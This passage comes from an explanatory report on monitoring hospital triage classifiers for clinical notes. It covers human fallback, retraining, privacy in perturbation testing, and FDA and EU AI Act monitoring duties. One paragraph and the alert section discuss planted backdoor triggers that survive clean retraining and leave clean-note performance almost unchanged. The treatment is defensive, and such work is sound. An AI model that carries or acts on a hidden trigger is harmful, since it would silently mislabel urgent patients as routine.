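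Having people sort notes instead of the classifier is easiest when the fault is limited to one phrase. If a fifth of the 1,000 daily notes contain "Seen in Clinic B", people need to sort 200 a day, which takes a little over three hours at one minute each. Sorting all 1,000 would take almost 17 hours, so the hospital has to decide in advance who would do it. Deleting the phrase before the notes reach the classifier is a quicker temporary fix, but it fails if the telephone number has the same effect.

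People also make mistakes. In the audit by Zecevic and colleagues, 32 of the 127 patients needed a kind of care the tool does not cover. Of the other 95, the hospital had booked 20 too early, too late, unnecessarily or not at all, whereas the tool's recommendations were wrong for 7. The exact numbers are uncertain because one gastroenterologist set the reference standard for every patient, but busy staff can be less accurate than a classifier with a minor fault when they take over its work. For a feature with a small effect, it may be better to keep the classifier running and have people check only the notes whose label changes when the feature is removed.

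Retraining can correct a model's reliance on an ordinary spurious feature, for instance by adding routine notes that contain the phrase. It is less reliable against a planted trigger. Yang and colleagues found that a trigger can survive further training on clean data, and *BadCLM* shows that one can leave performance on clean notes almost unchanged. A hospital that suspects a trigger should stop using the model, keep a copy for investigators and get a replacement from a different source.

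Once the hospital knows the phrase, it also has to check earlier notes. It can search for those containing the phrase and have people sort them again. If the phrase changes "urgent" to "routine", the reviewers start with the notes labelled "routine", because those patients may still be waiting.

### Who sees the alerts, and where the notes go

A clinician should see a flagged note the same day, because it may belong to a patient whose emergency the classifier has missed, and should sort it before seeing the classifier's label. An alarm on the weekly count can go to whoever maintains the classifier. A confirmed fault should be reported to the manufacturer and to the doctors and nurses who use the labels, since they will otherwise go on trusting them. A suspected trigger should be reported first to the hospital's security staff and a few others who need to know, because anyone who learns the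 exact words could use them while the classifier is still running.

Testing can also expose patients' information. If a hospital uses an outside language model to write the edits for a removal test, it sends its notes to another company. If the classifier runs on an outside service, the stability test sends each note's contents there 100 more times. When the removal test only requires deleting a fixed phrase, the hospital can make the edits on its own computers.

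The word-replacement test has a less obvious privacy problem, because it fills the copies with distinctive words from other notes. In a hospital archive, these include surnames, street names and rare diagnoses, so a reviewer reading a scrambled copy of one patient's note can see another patient's name. The collection that supplies the words should therefore contain no names, addresses or other identifying details.

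Zecevic and colleagues removed names, addresses and telephone numbers from the reports and ran a model with 14 billion weights on a hospital server with eight graphics processors. They used no outside services, and no identifiable information left either hospital trust. They note that some hospitals can send clinical text to outside models, but privacy and governance rules vary between institutions. Not every hospital has such a server, and a smaller model may be less accurate.

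### Rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. Its advice on monitoring appears in a draft guidance document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). According to the draft, a manufacturer's monitoring plan may cover:

- methods for detecting changes in performance and judging their effect on safety;
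- possible causes, such as shifts in the input data, different patients, changes in how people use the device, and missing or corrupted input;
- a plan for timely updates and corrections;
- procedures for telling users about the results.

The draft also warns that users may be less likely to notice a decline when a device is part of a highly automated process. A classifier that sorts notes before anyone reads them is part of such a process.

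Most of this is advice. FDA guidance documents do not generally create legal duties, and "should" in them means a recommendation. The FDA generally does not require manufacturers to submit a monitoring plan for devices it clears through the 510(k) route, which is for devices substantially equivalent to an existing one. It may require a plan for a new type of device, and it can make one a condition of approval under its strictest route. Whatever the route, manufacturers have other binding duties, such as reporting deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the agency.

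The draft's section on monitoring does not mention perturbation tests. Its section on validation comes closer. Under that section, manufacturers should assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data" where the risk justifies it. Tests with realistic noise would fit that description well. A test that removes a template phrase could fit too, if the manufacturer considers a change of template foreseeable.

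The FDA's draft guidance dates from January 2025 and is not yet final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made finalising it a top priority for fiscal year 2027, along with drafting advice on generative AI. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The topics included monitoring tools and triggers for reassessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

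In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that addresses further questions raised by classifiers built on general language models. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, summarises the FDA's ideas on monitoring, which include repeating benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples, and watching for a decline in performance. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards. It also asks how manufacturers should detect changes in a language model supplied by another company, and how to divide monitoring between manufacturers, hospitals and others.

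A hospital could test updates to a text classifier using the paper's idea of a "shadow deployment", in which a device processes real cases without affecting anyone's care. The hospital could run the new version this way for a few weeks, apply the removal and stability tests to it, and switch over only if it passes.

Another of the paper's proposals would let model suppliers file confidential information about their models with the FDA. Device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The proposals are not yet policy. The agency's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and invites comments until 19 October 2026.

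Some hospital software falls outside these rules. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision-support functions the law excludes from the definition of a device, and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that excluded software does not have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after release. The National Law Review's rough test is that software is probably outside device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and makes its reasoning clear enough for a clinician to evaluate, but probably inside if it gives time-critical instructions or hides its logic. A classifier that reorders notes in an emergency queue without giving reasons looks closer to the second description, though a lawyer would need to examine the particular product. If the software is excluded, the hospital may be the only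 organisation monitoring it.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that an agreement of May 2026 kept AI-enabled medical devices under both the high-risk rules and the existing medical device rules. According to Cooley, another law firm, the resulting amendments came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

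Article 72 of the Act covers monitoring after release. As the law firm CMS summarises it, the provider of a high-risk system must collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use that data to check whether the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the analysis must include how the system interacts with other AI systems. These could include a spelling corrector or dictation program that feeds text to a classifier, if it uses AI.

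The provider must also have a written monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance, with a template for such plans, by 2 September 2027 (European Commission, *Article 72*, amended text). A device maker that already has a monitoring plan under the medical device rules can add the new duties to it instead of running a second system. Under Article 73, providers will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

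Article 72 does not require perturbation tests or any other particular method. A provider could include perturbation tests in its plan as one source of performance data, and the records from step 6 would help document the results. The tests could not replace data on how accurately the system labels real patients' notes.
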